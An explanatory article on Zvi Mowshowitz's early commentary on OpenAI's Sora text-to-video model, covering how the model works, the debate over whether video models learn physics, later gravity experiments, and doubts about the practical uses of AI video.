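# Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI's Sora video model, February 2024

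## What OpenAI showed and how Mowshowitz first responded

Sora was a text-to-video AI model, which generated video clips from written descriptions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, previewed it on 15 February 2024, presenting it as a step towards AI that can simulate the physical world. OpenAI built a separate Sora app in September 2025 and announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue the app, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

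Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the widely read AI newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, was among those who responded at length in the first week. He had previously been a professional Magic: The Gathering card player, a sports bettor and a trader, and his weekly AI posts grew out of weekly posts on COVID-19, as he told Patrick McKenzie in the interview *Bet on it*. Each issue collects the week's news and other people's posts, with his comments in between. Mowshowitz warns readers that he condenses quotations, usually without marking the change, and that he publishes too fast to check everything.

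Mowshowitz's first views on Sora come from three sources. The earliest is an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *OpenAI Sora, Google Gemini, and Meta with Zvi Mowshowitz*, released on 21 February. In it he talks with the host, Nathan Labenz, and mentions a draft titled "Sora What". The finished post of that name dates the preview to "last Thursday". The third source, the newsletter issue "AI #52: Oops", covers a ChatGPT malfunction of 20 February and its repair. Both posts therefore date from about 22 February, a week after the preview.

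### The preview

OpenAI's announcement page, *Sora*, showed clips of up to a minute, which the company said were unmodified output from the model. In the best-known clip, a stylish woman walks down a neon-lit Tokyo street. Halfway through, the view cuts to a close-up of her face that matches the earlier shots, and apparently nobody had asked for the cut, according to *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model could also animate a still image, extend an existing video, or fill in a video's missing frames.

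When OpenAI announced Sora, the startup Runway already sold a text-to-video tool, Meta had one called Emu Video, and Google had shown Lumiere the month before. Business Insider's *Sam Altman just reminded everyone why OpenAI is leading the pack* (2024) attributed the greater excitement around Sora partly to showmanship. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invited people on X to send in captions and posted videos made from them. The YouTuber MrBeast asked for a monkey playing chess in a park, and someone else asked for golden retrievers recording a podcast on a mountain. This was a better test than a page of prepared examples because outsiders chose the prompts. It was still a weak test because, as Mowshowitz remarked, Altman's account answered few enough requests that it could have picked out the good results.

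The public could not try the model. OpenAI gave access to "red teamers", outside experts who look for ways to misuse a system before its release, and to some visual artists, designers and filmmakers. It said it was showing the work early to get outside feedback and give the public a sense of what was coming.

OpenAI also listed failures. Sora might show a person biting into a cookie but leave no bite mark. It might confuse left and right, or fail to follow a prompt that describes events over time, such as a particular camera movement. OpenAI's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), released the same day, also described glass that does not shatter properly, objects that appear from nowhere, and long clips that stop making sense partway through.

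### How Sora works

A minute of video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 30 frames a second contains about 3.7 billion pixels, far too many for a neural network to handle one by one. OpenAI therefore first trained one network to compress raw video, in both space and time, into a much smaller set of numbers, and a second network, the decoder, to turn those numbers back into pixels. Sora works only on the compressed version. Nearly all large image and video generators now do the same, according to *Generative Models* (2026), a technical overview of the field.

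OpenAI borrowed the next step from language models, which read and write text as tokens, short fragments of words. It cuts the compressed video into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover an area of the picture and a stretch of time, and Sora treats each patch as a language model treats a token. A photograph counts as a video with a single frame, so OpenAI could also train Sora on still images.

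The generating is done by diffusion, a method in which a network learns to recover clean data from noise. During training the network receives patches with random noise mixed in, together with a text describing the video, and has to predict the clean patches. In the textbook version the noisy patch is

x_t = a_t · x_0 + s_t · ε,

where x_0 is the clean patch, ε is random noise, and the two weights a_t and s_t set how much of each goes into the mixture. Training shrinks the squared difference between the network's guess and x_0, over many videos and many levels of noise. OpenAI published no formula for Sora, so its own version may differ in detail.

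To make a new video, Sora starts from patches of pure noise, arranged in a grid that sets the clip's shape and length. The network removes the noise over many steps, guided by the prompt, and the decoder turns the result into pixels. Sora processes many frames together, which OpenAI said keeps a subject the same even when it goes out of view for a while.

The network that removes the noise is a transformer, the design behind modern language models, which can draw on all the other tokens when processing each one. A transformer trained to remove noise is called a diffusion transformer. OpenAI showed samples from several stages of training, made from the same prompts and starting noise. The samples improve markedly as training compute increases.

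OpenAI also kept each training video at its native size, whereas earlier systems usually cropped and trimmed their videos to one standard format, such as four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels. To test this choice, OpenAI trained a second version of the model on square crops. That version sometimes left the subject partly out of the picture, while Sora framed it better. Training on native sizes also let one model produce both widescreen and vertical video, and draft a clip at low resolution before making the full-resolution version.

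OpenAI's other choice was to train Sora on highly detailed captions. A text-to-video model needs videos paired with descriptions, and the descriptions found with most videos are poor. OpenAI trained a separate model to write better ones for the whole training set, a technique it had already used for its image generator DALL·E 3. When a user types a short prompt, a GPT language model first expands it into a long one like the captions Sora was trained on. OpenAI reported that the detailed captions made the videos match the text more closely.

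The technical report states that it leaves out "model and implementation details", and it gives neither the size of the model nor the amount of compute. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* notes that the report also has no quantitative results, no comparison with earlier systems, and nothing about where the training videos came from or how OpenAI selected them. The square-crop model framed its subjects worse in the examples on the page, but readers could not tell how often this happened.

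### Mowshowitz's reading of the method

Mowshowitz thought there was little mystery in what OpenAI had disclosed. The company had done "standard OpenAI things", which meant it had collected a lot of data, used a lot of compute and pushed scale as hard as it could. The innovations it was willing to discuss seemed minor to him, on the level of not cropping the videos. He did not mean this as a put-down. He wrote that using massively more compute and getting "a lot of the fiddly details" right had been the winning formula for some time, and that people should not underestimate it. He also presumed that OpenAI had made other important improvements it was not disclosing.

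The first part of this fits the technical report well, since OpenAI chose to show two comparisons, one about compute and one about a detail of data handling. The presumption about hidden improvements is harder to check. The DeepLearning.AI article offers a little support for it. Based on some of the clips, the article suggests that OpenAI also trained Sora to predict later tokens and to fill in tokens between others, in addition to the noise removal the company described. That is an inference from finished videos, and other explanations are possible.

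A reader who commented under "Sora What" thought Mowshowitz had overlooked the most important disclosure, that Sora is a diffusion transformer. The design comes from *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), and the commenter pointed out that William Peebles had since become a co-lead of the Sora project. Most earlier image diffusion models used a U-Net, an older type of network that shrinks an image in stages and then builds it up again. Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer and found that the images consistently improved as the network did more computation per image, whether they enlarged the network or cut the image into more patches. They measured quality by FID, a score of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Their largest model reached 2.27 on a standard test with images of 256 by 256 pixels,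 better than every earlier diffusion model.

The commenter read Sora's performance as a vindication of that paper and expected it to lead others to combine transformers with diffusion. "Vindication" somewhat overstated the evidence in February 2024, because OpenAI published no comparison between Sora and a U-Net trained on the same videos with the same compute. The prediction has held up. *Generative Models* describes diffusion transformers as a dominant family of modern generative models, and lists Sora and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 among the systems built on them.

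The comment also adds something missing from Mowshowitz's explanation. More compute helps only if the design keeps improving as compute grows, which is the property Peebles and Xie had measured. Mowshowitz could have made a stronger case for scale by including the commenter's point about architecture alongside his formula.

### Impressive, but expected

Mowshowitz wrote that Sora was "definitely technically impressive" but not "unexpected". On the podcast he called it a large technical leap over earlier systems, but also said that in some sense he did not see what the big deal was. Most of his reservations were about what anyone would use it for. In "AI #52" he used the phrase "a big deal" for Gemini 1.5 Pro instead, a language model Google had announced the same day as Sora, and he thought people were paying it too little attention.

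The day after Sora's announcement, machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert called it "remarkably good" in Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Sora for video, Gemini 1.5's infinite context* and likewise wrote that people had known it was coming. Google had introduced its Lumiere video model only weeks earlier, which also suggests that a model like Sora was on its way. But by Mowshowitz's account, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said only days before the announcement that nobody knew how to produce video of this kind.

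People disagreed more about how much the achievement meant. Stephen Balaban, who runs the cloud-computing company Lambda, took the improvement with compute as the strongest evidence yet that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, which he thought was only one or two orders of magnitude of compute away. Mowshowitz did not share that view and wrote that Sora had not changed his mind much. His caution seems right given what OpenAI had published. The comparison showed video samples getting better with training but included no measurement that anyone could extend to other abilities.

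More deflating evidence came from Nick St. Pierre, a creative director who gave Sora's prompts to Midjourney, a popular generator of still images. Mowshowitz found the result fascinating and wrote that St. Pierre had gone through videos made at users' request, and that "in each case" Midjourney's picture looked remarkably like the video. In the thread as Merca2.0 reproduced it, St. Pierre wrote only that it was interesting how similar "some" of them were. At least three of his prompts, for gold-rush California, a spaceman in a red knitted helmet and a stack of old televisions, match clips from OpenAI's own showcase, which *Dream Theater* (2024), a post on the community site MetaFilter, listed on the day of the preview. If this is the thread Mowshowitz had in mind, he overstated the match and got the origin of the prompts wrong.

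The prompts were long and specific, down to the man's age and the cloth of his coat, and St. Pierre set Midjourney to a widescreen format, so some resemblance was to be expected. Still, if an existing product could already produce a similar frame, much of what made Sora's clips striking at first glance was not new. The advance was in keeping such a frame coherent through a minute of movement, which a comparison of stills cannot measure.

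### The timing of the preview

Google had announced Gemini 1.5 Pro only hours before Sora appeared. Gemini could take in up to a million tokens, many times more than its rivals, but most people talked about Sora instead. On the podcast, Labenz asked why OpenAI would announce something it was not releasing. Mowshowitz first gave ordinary reasons, such as recruitment and publicity. He then offered what he called an obvious hypothesis: OpenAI had been holding Sora back, and Altman decided to announce it when somebody told him about Google's news. Mowshowitz added that he had "no actual evidence for it".

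Labenz replied that Altman had denied this. Mowshowitz said he was not confident that it had happened, but added of Altman's denial, "he would, wouldn't he?" Labenz was more inclined to believe Altman because, while testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, he had found Altman's public statements a good guide to what was coming.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Sora* (2024), published the day after the preview, made the same charge as Mowshowitz and cited a rumour from an anonymous leaker that OpenAI had had Sora ready since the previous March. If true, the rumour would mean that OpenAI was free to choose its date, but it would not explain why it chose that Thursday. An OpenAI employee gave a different motive in a post that Tech Newsday's *OpenAI faces social media backlash with launch of Sora* quoted after it was deleted. The employee said the hope was that a small public demonstration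 would set "a social response into gear". This agrees with the company's official reason for showing the work early, but it does not explain the choice of day either.

So the case rests on the coincidence of dates. Labenz recalled that Meta also announced a video model on 15 February, and Interconnects counted an unannounced model from the French company Mistral among that day's news. When several laboratories publish so often, two large announcements will sometimes fall on the same day by chance. Mowshowitz's guess is plausible, and he presented it only as a guess.

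## Whether Sora simulates the physical world

By "world simulator" OpenAI means a model that can reproduce how the physical or digital world behaves, and not only how it looks. The technical report's argument that Sora is an early version of one goes roughly like this:

1. Sora already has some abilities that a simulator needs. People and objects keep their places in three-dimensional space as the camera moves. Objects often persist while they are hidden or out of frame. Simple actions have lasting effects, so a painter's brush strokes stay on the canvas.
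2. Nobody built these abilities in. OpenAI called them "purely phenomena of scale".
3. Continued scaling is therefore a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical and digital world.

The conclusion also assumes that these abilities will keep improving with scale until the gaps close, but OpenAI gave no evidence for that. Its evidence for the second step was thin too, since it did not count how often objects persisted at each stage of training. Its examples also conflict. In the technical report, OpenAI mentions a man who leaves bite marks in a burger, but on the announcement page it warns that a cookie may stay whole after a bite.

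### Three things the claim could mean

The strongest version of the claim that Sora simulates the physical world is that it computes physics. A physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, takes a list of objects and their positions, works out where each will be a moment later, and then draws the view. An object that passes behind a wall stays on the list, so it comes out on the other side.

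A weaker version of the claim is that Sora has learned regularities that work like folk physics, the rules of thumb people use to predict how objects move. For example, someone can catch a ball without solving an equation. Such a model should do well in familiar situations and badly in strange ones.

The weakest version of the claim is that Sora only reproduces how things look. It would then generate a falling cup by reproducing how such images usually change, without representing the cup itself.

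The investor David Friedberg made the strong claim on the All-In podcast that Sora had learned physics on its own. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, called Sora a "data-driven physics engine", which is more ambiguous because "engine" suggests computation, while "data-driven" means that nobody wrote the rules. Fan also thought it likely that OpenAI had trained Sora on footage from game engines. Mowshowitz treated this as the sensible version of a rumour that OpenAI had used a game engine to teach Sora movement. He cited the AI researcher Sherjil Ozair, who called the rumour silly because models learn movement easily. By Mowshowitz's account, the philosopher Raphaël Millière thought Fan was probably right but wanted more research. Training on game-engine footage would give a model clean examples of rule-governed motion, but it would not build a game engine into the model.

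### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued for the weakest version. In *Sora's Surreal Physics*, he looked for impossible events in OpenAI's clips. In one clip, a man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt and disappears as the camera pans around. In the same clip, a chair floats and changes shape. In another, wolf pups appear and disappear. On a building site, a vehicle drives over pipes that look almost flat, and a few seconds later the pipes are stacked several feet high.

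Marcus pointed out that most of these events never happen in real footage, so Sora cannot have copied them. He concluded that the fault lies in how the system reconstructs a scene, and that more data will not fix it. He also doubted that a system without object permanence should count as a world model, because lasting objects are the most central thing such a model has to represent. Infants have some grasp of object permanence by four or five months. He called Sora "a model of how images change over time". In a second post, *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, he added that when physics and image prediction conflict, Sora follows image prediction.

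Mowshowitz replied in one line that everybody already knew the model got physics wrong in places, and that Marcus should stop spoiling the fun. This does not address Marcus's argument that the type of mistake indicated a limit that scaling would not remove, though it would be a fair reply to somebody who had only listed mistakes.

Mowshowitz also cited a better reply from Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, who observed that humans mostly rely on folk physics too. This is a good answer to the complaint that Sora does not do real physics. It works less well against Marcus's examples, because object permanence is about the most basic part of folk physics, and even people who cannot explain why a thrown ball curves expect a man to still exist when he walks behind another man.

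Marcus's argument is weakest where it concludes that "more data will not fix it". An error that does not come from the data shows that the model has generalised badly, but a larger model, or one with more varied training, might still generalise better.

Yann LeCun also denied that videos like Sora's showed any understanding of the physical world. Mowshowitz mocked him for keeping to this view days after LeCun had said that nobody knew how to make such video. The failed prediction is a reason to trust LeCun's forecasts less. But Sora showed only that a company could make realistic video, and left open whether doing so requires understanding the physical world.

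### Heuristics, dreams and a bet about gravity

Mowshowitz's position was closer to Marcus's than his one-line reply suggests. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that people have a rough idea of what happens when they throw a ball, which is enough to get through the day, and he presumed that Sora was similar. He thought it was doing its "normal vibey heuristical thing" rather than the maths of a real physics engine. At sufficient scale, he said, this looks like physics most of the time, but then a glass breaks and something very weird happens.

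He compared Sora's videos with dreams and said that a recording of a person's dreams, if one could be made, would probably contain far more contradictions than Sora's clips do. This somewhat weakens Marcus's argument, because dreamers have a working model of the world and still produce nonsense, so nonsense in Sora's videos does not prove that it lacks such a model. But the comparison gives no reason to think Sora has one. A person who dreams of a vanishing staircase can show a working model by walking down a real staircase after waking, and there was no equivalent evidence for Sora.

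Labenz went further. He thought language models start by copying surface patterns and, with scale, form more abstract concepts in their middle layers, while keeping many random associations. He expected the same of video models. He said he would bet that anyone who looked hard enough inside Sora would find a representation of gravitational acceleration, some approximation of a quadratic function that becomes active when an object falls. He thought even a fairly small model might learn this, because falling balls are a clean and repeatable signal.

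Mowshowitz partly agreed with Labenz. He was sure that Sora had learned the principles behind "some very basic stuff", and he did not rule out that it calculated some equations. But he did not infer a broader understanding from this, because he thought much of what appeared in the clips came from examples and heuristics. Even if Labenz won his bet about falling balls, Mowshowitz could still be right about nearly everything else in the clips.

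### The Moon test

Labenz then asked how anyone could find out. He suggested giving Sora a picture of a man holding up a giant boulder, with no accompanying text, to see whether the boulder crushed him. Mowshowitz wanted a test in which background information changes the right answer, such as telling Sora that the scene is on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth of Earth's, and checking whether a thrown ball follows the correct path.

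The simplest version uses a dropped ball. Without air resistance, a ball dropped from height h lands after

t = √(2h / g),

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s² on Earth and about 1.62 m/s² on the Moon. From 1.5 metres the fall takes about 0.55 seconds on Earth and 1.36 seconds on the Moon. At 30 frames a second, that is about 17 frames against 41. A ball thrown at the same speed and angle would go about six times as high and six times as far.

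Nearly every falling ball on video falls under Earth's gravity, so a model that works from remembered examples will tend to show the ball landing at about frame 17, whatever location the prompt gives. If a model has instead learned the rule, with gravity as a separate quantity, it can change gravity without changing anything else.

The test is easier to pass by accident than it looks. Film of astronauts on the Moon exists, so the words "on the Moon" might lead Sora to produce slow, floating motion without simulating gravity. Playing an ordinary clip at about 40% of its normal speed produces exactly the right fall for the Moon. A strict version of the test would include something that gravity does not affect, such as a light that blinks once a second, and check that it keeps normal time. It would also try gravity values for which hardly any footage exists. At half of Earth's gravity, for example,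 the ball should land after 0.78 seconds, at about frame 23.

Another problem is that the prompt may supply the physics. OpenAI had a GPT model expand users' prompts, and that model could add the words "falls slowly" to a prompt about an object on the Moon. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem for video models in general, since an apple may fall either because the model has captured the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt told it to. Mowshowitz partly allowed for this, saying that a failure would count against Sora, while a success would be only some evidence in its favour.

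### Learned rules or nearest examples

The cleanest evidence on whether video models learn physical rules or imitate examples comes from small models. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained diffusion transformers, the type of model Sora uses, on simulated videos of coloured balls that rolled, collided or fell. The model saw the first three frames and had to generate the rest. The researchers knew the simulator's laws exactly, so they could compare each ball's speed in the generated video with the correct speed.

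For a ball rolling at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos, had an average error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the range it had trained on. This was close to perfect, since the measuring method alone produced an error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce this error. As a medium-sized model's training set grew from 30,000 videos to 300,000 and then three million, its error went from 0.433 to 0.328 and then 0.358.

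The errors also suggested that the models were instead imitating the most similar training videos, which Kang and colleagues called "case-based" generalisation. They trained one model only on fast balls, some rolling left and some right, and then showed it a slow ball rolling right. In the model's output the ball sometimes reversed direction, apparently because a leftward video was the nearest match. In another experiment, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, the model turned it into a square, with no exceptions in 1,400 trials.

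Scale did help the model handle new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulator, the researchers combined eight types of object in groups of four and held back ten of the 70 possible groups for testing. When the model had trained on six groups, people judged 67% of its test videos physically abnormal. With 60 groups, this fell to 10%. For a smaller model trained on the same 60 groups, the figure was 24%.

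These results partly support both sides of the 2024 argument. A commenter on "Sora What" had argued that with enough data and compute, folk physics becomes real physics within the domains a robot can observe. Kang and colleagues' near-perfect scores inside the training range and the collapse outside it both fit that claim well. Marcus's prediction that more data would not help was right for extrapolation but wrong for new combinations. Kang and colleagues' largest model had only 456 million parameters and was trained only on simple shapes, so a large model trained on varied real footage might behave differently.

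### Sora against real footage

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested Sora itself, along with other models, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 physical events, such as a rubber duck interrupting a row of falling dominoes. They recorded each event twice from three angles, making 396 videos. Each model received the start of an event and had to generate the next five seconds. The Physics-IQ score compares where, when and how much movement occurs in the generated and real videos, as well as their pixels. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the real one as closely as two recordings of the same event match each other.

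Of the eight systems, a version of Google's VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5, and Sora scored lowest, at 10.0. But Sora's videos looked the most real. When the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real video and a generated one and asked which was generated, it correctly picked Sora's only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sora's score exaggerates its weakness. It often cut to a new shot although the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and cuts greatly lower the score. Motamed and colleagues expected a version that followed the instruction to do substantially better. Sora also started from a single frame, which does not show how fast anything is moving, while the winning system was given several. The paper's conclusion that realism and physical understanding are unrelated rests on only eight systems, too few to rule out a moderate link. But the gap between Sora's results for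 realism and physical understanding is hard to explain away entirely, and it supports Marcus's distinction between how the world looks and how it works.

### Gravity in newer models

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test close to Mowshowitz's on Veo 3, a video model Google released that year. They gave the model a starting image and a short instruction for each of 62 tasks and judged twelve attempts at each. In one task, objects fall under gravity, first on Earth and then on the Moon. Veo 3 succeeded in six of twelve attempts in each setting.

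The model can thus respond suitably to the word "moon" at least some of the time, but the researchers judged success by eye and reported no fall times. Google's service also rewrites prompts with a language model. The researchers found that a language model alone could not reliably solve three of the other tasks, but they did not check this one. In another test, the camera zoomed in on a person at a window and back out, and Veo 3 restored the original scene in all twelve attempts. The test covered only one scene, but it showed the sort of continuity that Marcus said Sora lacked.

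In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) measured fall times. They gave six models pictures of sports balls at known heights between 0.5 and 4 metres, had the models generate the falls, and calculated the gravity implied by each landing time. The models' averages ranged from 1.51 to 2.27 m/s², so balls in ordinary scenes fell roughly as they would on the Moon. At Veo 3's average of 2.27, a ball dropped from 1.5 metres would land after 1.15 seconds, compared with 1.36 seconds on the Moon and 0.55 on Earth. A model like this could come close to passing the Moon test even if the word "Moon" had no effect on its output, so the test has to compare a Moon clip with an Earth clip from the same model.

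A generated video has no known scale for distance or time, so a slow fall might only mean slow motion or a larger scene than intended. Stating the heights in the prompt made no significant difference. Speeding up each model's videos by a fixed factor brought the average accelerations near 9.81 m/s², but individual Veo 3 clips still ranged from 1.3 to 29 m/s².

The researchers therefore dropped two identical balls from different heights in the same video. Both should fall equally far in equal time, so the landing times must satisfy

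t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂.

Gravity, scale and frame rate all cancel out of this equation, so a correct video would pass whatever their values. The models failed this test too. The last column of the table gives the average number of extra frames, at 24 frames a second, that the upper ball needed to cover the distance the lower ball had fallen. The correct value is zero, and a negative number means the upper ball fell too fast.

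| Model | Average gravity (m/s²) | Median gravity (m/s²) | Upper ball's delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B (Nvidia) | 1.85 | 1.30 | −2.8 |
| Cosmos 14B (Nvidia) | 1.51 | 1.01 | 4.0 |
| Wan 5B (Alibaba) | 1.81 | 1.24 | −4.2 |
| Wan 14B (Alibaba) | 2.18 | 1.19 | 2.2 |
| Veo 3 (Google) | 2.27 | 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Wan 5B after extra training | 6.43 | 6.38 | −1.0 |

Two balls in one scene fell as if under different gravity, which is strong evidence against the claim that these models compute physics. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also concluded that larger models do worse, but their figures don't support this, because the larger Wan model's delay was nearer to zero than the smaller one's. The two pairs of models do show that size alone did not fix the problem.

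The table's last row is the most favorable result for Labenz. The researchers trained a small add-on to Wan 5B on 100 clips of single falling balls. Average gravity rose to 6.43, and the improvement carried over to pairs of balls and to blocks sliding down slopes, neither of which was in the extra training. They suggested that the model already contained some usable knowledge of gravity but gave it too little weight. This supports his bet only indirectly, because they inferred it from the videos and did not find the representation inside the network.

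*World Models*, a survey from June 2026, takes about the same view of current video models as Mowshowitz took of Sora. They capture statistical regularities in physical behaviour, such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but do not enforce physical laws. The survey leaves open whether training on video alone can ever be enough. The argument for it is that predicting the next frame well eventually requires knowing how things move, while the argument against is that a model that never acts on the world has great difficulty telling causes from correlations. OpenAI still aims to build world simulators, and in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the people behind Sora's successor say these could one day run scientific experiments.

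### From video to general intelligence

OpenAI called the ability to understand and simulate the real world an important milestone on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Stephen Balaban took Sora as evidence that scaling alone would soon reach AGI. He said he was not an "AI doomer" but was concerned about such an unpredictable future.

Mowshowitz did not say why Sora had hardly changed his mind about this, but he had not found Sora unexpected, which probably explains much of his reaction. Evidence should raise confidence in a belief only to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that scaling alone leads to AGI. They put the chance of video improving this much at 95% if that view is right and 85% if it is wrong, since video could improve a great deal without AGI following. Seeing Sora should then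 raise their 30% to about 32%. For Sora to justify a large update, Balaban would have to think that such a model was unlikely unless scaling leads to AGI.

On the podcast, Mowshowitz distinguished a model's "core intelligence level" from improvements that companies can add around it, such as a longer memory for text or tools that let it act as an agent. He said that nobody had yet shown a system with a substantially higher core intelligence level than GPT-4, and that Sora's videos were not evidence either way. He did not know whether the laboratories had reached a limit or people had just forgotten that a year is not very long.

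## What AI video would be useful for

Mowshowitz judges AI products largely by their "mundane utility", his term for the ordinary practical value people get from AI today. He wrote that he had seen it with text, images and sound, but mostly did not see it with video. TheWrap's *What Is Sora For?* similarly rated Sora and similar products high on "cool factor" but low on utility. It pointed out that they had no natural user, whereas coders and students had seen the value of ChatGPT immediately.

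### Why he doubted it

On The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz began by saying that a lot can go wrong in a video. A picture has few enough details that a user can edit it, work around its faults or ask for a thousand versions. A video has far more details, and a single odd one can spoil it for anyone paying attention.

The number of attempts needed can grow quickly with the number of details. Suppose each detail comes out right with probability p, independently of the others. A clip with n details then comes out entirely right with probability pⁿ, which takes 1/pⁿ attempts on average. If p is 0.99, a picture with 20 details needs about 1.2 attempts, while a clip with 460 details needs about 100. If p rises to 0.999, the same clip needs only about 1.6. This is a rough calculation with invented numbers, and real errors are not independent, but it suggests that the problem could be severe with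 one model and nearly gone a few models later. Mowshowitz limited his claim to "anything like the current tech level".

Based on his experience with images, he also thought that generators work well for people who will accept anything in a general style, but badly for people who want something specific. Most professional video is specific, since a director needs a particular actor to make a particular gesture in the same room as before. He expected little from text-to-video models "until we can say exactly what we want, and get it". He thought they would eventually offer that control, through editing tools, general progress and AI agents that handle the many steps.

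A commenter on his post disagreed about images. The commenter routinely produced the exact picture they had in mind, using tools such as ControlNet, which lets a user fix a pose or an outline in advance. This took skill, but the commenter found it a hundred times faster than working without AI. The reply is a good one because Mowshowitz's complaint applies mainly to people who rely on a prompt alone. The commenter also predicted that within two years a team of five to ten people would make the equivalent of a $500 million Marvel film in six months, for less than $1 million. In March 2026, a month after that deadline, 404 Media's *Disney's OpenAI Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Save Hollywood* described other attempts to bring AI into Hollywood as underwhelming, quietly shelved or without an audience. 404 Media is hostile to AI video, but a blockbuster made for under $1 million would have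 been hard to miss.

Mowshowitz was watching the television series Severance, and much of what he liked about it depended on knowing that particular people had chosen to tell that story and explore those ideas. If an AI produced exactly the same show, he would be very impressed, but it "would not be speaking to me in the same way". He added that people like to compare their experiences of a show, which they cannot do if everyone watches something different. The screenwriter John August had made a similar point the day after Sora's preview. He said that people who make a film have a sense of why they are doing what they are doing, and he doubted that a machine could have this without consciousness. Mowshowitz, however, allowed that AI might one day become good enough to overcome the disadvantage.

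This is a good reason to doubt that people will type a prompt and get a series they love. It applies much less to a director who uses AI for individual shots, because a person still makes the choices. It hardly applies to advertisements or training videos, which few people watch because of who made them.

Finally, Mowshowitz considered the cost. He used a figure of $0.50 a minute, which probably came from forecasts about Sora at the end of 2025, since OpenAI was not yet selling it. He called this tiny for some purposes and a lot for others, especially if a user has to try repeatedly or will watch the result only once. At that price, 90 minutes of video would cost $45 if every clip worked the first time and $4,500 if each clip took 100 attempts. That is trivial for a film, but at 100 attempts per clip, a one-minute video made to amuse a friend would cost $50, which is a lot for something watched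 once.

Early users needed even more attempts. One film-maker guessed that the ratio of generated to finished footage was about 300 to 1, according to Boing Boing (2024). At that ratio, generating a 90-minute film would cost $13,500, which is still very little, but somebody would have to look through 450 hours of clips. Boing Boing doubted that Sora saved any work, since film-makers would spend as long as before and have less control over the result.

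Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) was more optimistic about films. It described the "dumbest possible way" to make one: GPT-4 writes a plot and expands it into an outline of 100 one-minute scenes, then Sora generates each scene. According to the post, this would not work yet, partly because the actors would change from scene to scene, but incremental improvement would be enough. On the prediction market Manifold, the probability that AI would make a pretty good full-length film by 2028 rose from about 30% to about 40% after Sora's preview. At Mowshowitz's price, the whole film would cost $50.

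### Uses that need less control

Labenz disagreed on the podcast, citing a short film called The Frost. Two of his colleagues at Waymark, a company that makes video advertisements for small businesses, had led its production about a year earlier. The team made all the film's pictures with DALL·E 2, OpenAI's newest image generator at the time. One of their biggest problems was keeping a character's face the same from picture to picture, so they looked for "archetypes", descriptions that happened to produce nearly the same person every time. They added slow zooms and falling snow to the still images. By Labenz's account, the film runs 20 minutes and appeared at a couple of festivals. It is set in Antarctica, and he said they could not have made anything like it on their budget without AI.

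The Frost shows that determined people can get something fairly specific out of a poor tool. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's point about Severance, because people supplied the story and chose every picture. He replied that AI would probably add flourishes and edits to work people were doing anyway, and that he was still sceptical of AI producing the whole thing. If he were making a film, he would prepare a starting image very carefully and give it to the video generator, perhaps with a second image for the end of the shot.

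Labenz agreed about stills and described a use that avoids most of Mowshowitz's objections. More than 90% of Waymark's customers have no video of their business, but most have decent photographs. A restaurant could animate a photograph of people eating for a second or two. Less can go wrong in such a short clip, and the photograph already determines what should be in it. Labenz had tried the existing products and found none good enough for a local business to put on television, but he would bet that Sora was.

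The economist Tyler Cowen also expected Sora to affect advertising early. He thought it had profound implications for many industries, starting with the media, although he agreed that it would not put Hollywood out of business. Mowshowitz accepted that "something vaguely evocative" for an advertisement would become easier and cheaper to make. This is a larger concession than he made it sound, because much advertising only needs to be vaguely evocative.

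Mowshowitz was less impressed by two other suggestions. Andrew Curran, who comments on AI news, was excited that Sora could make still images and do design work. Mowshowitz was still not convinced, and existing image generators already did much of this. Someone he called Anton thought Tesla should buy every AI chip it could get, at any price, because its cars collect so much video, but Mowshowitz wrote that he would not do that. A commenter gave a better version of the idea, in which a company uses generated video to show a robot plausible situations it has not yet met. The events in such video must be realistic, but nobody needs to enjoy watching it, so the argument about human choices and most of the argument about small visual flaws do not apply.

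Mowshowitz was much more hopeful about games. He expected them to gain intelligent characters, plots that adapt to the player's choices and eventually full virtual worlds. He also expected games to improve relative to films and television, but saw them as a different art form that "won't be replacing Netflix".

Mowshowitz admitted that he had been "a video skeptic in many ways long before AI". He tells people who want to fill their work with video to write text instead, or perhaps record audio. He had never been tempted to generate a video himself. Many people like video more than he does, so his lack of interest is weak evidence about the market. He ended by inviting readers to prove him wrong.

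### From release to the Sora app

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024 to people who paid $20 or $200 a month for ChatGPT, in most countries outside Europe. The programmer Simon Willison asked for a pelican riding a bicycle along a coastal path, and halfway through the clip the pelican was suddenly cycling the other way. He did not mind much, because OpenAI did not expect one prompt to give a usable video and had built the product around editing and remixing clips. Mowshowitz had described this problem and expected this sort of remedy.

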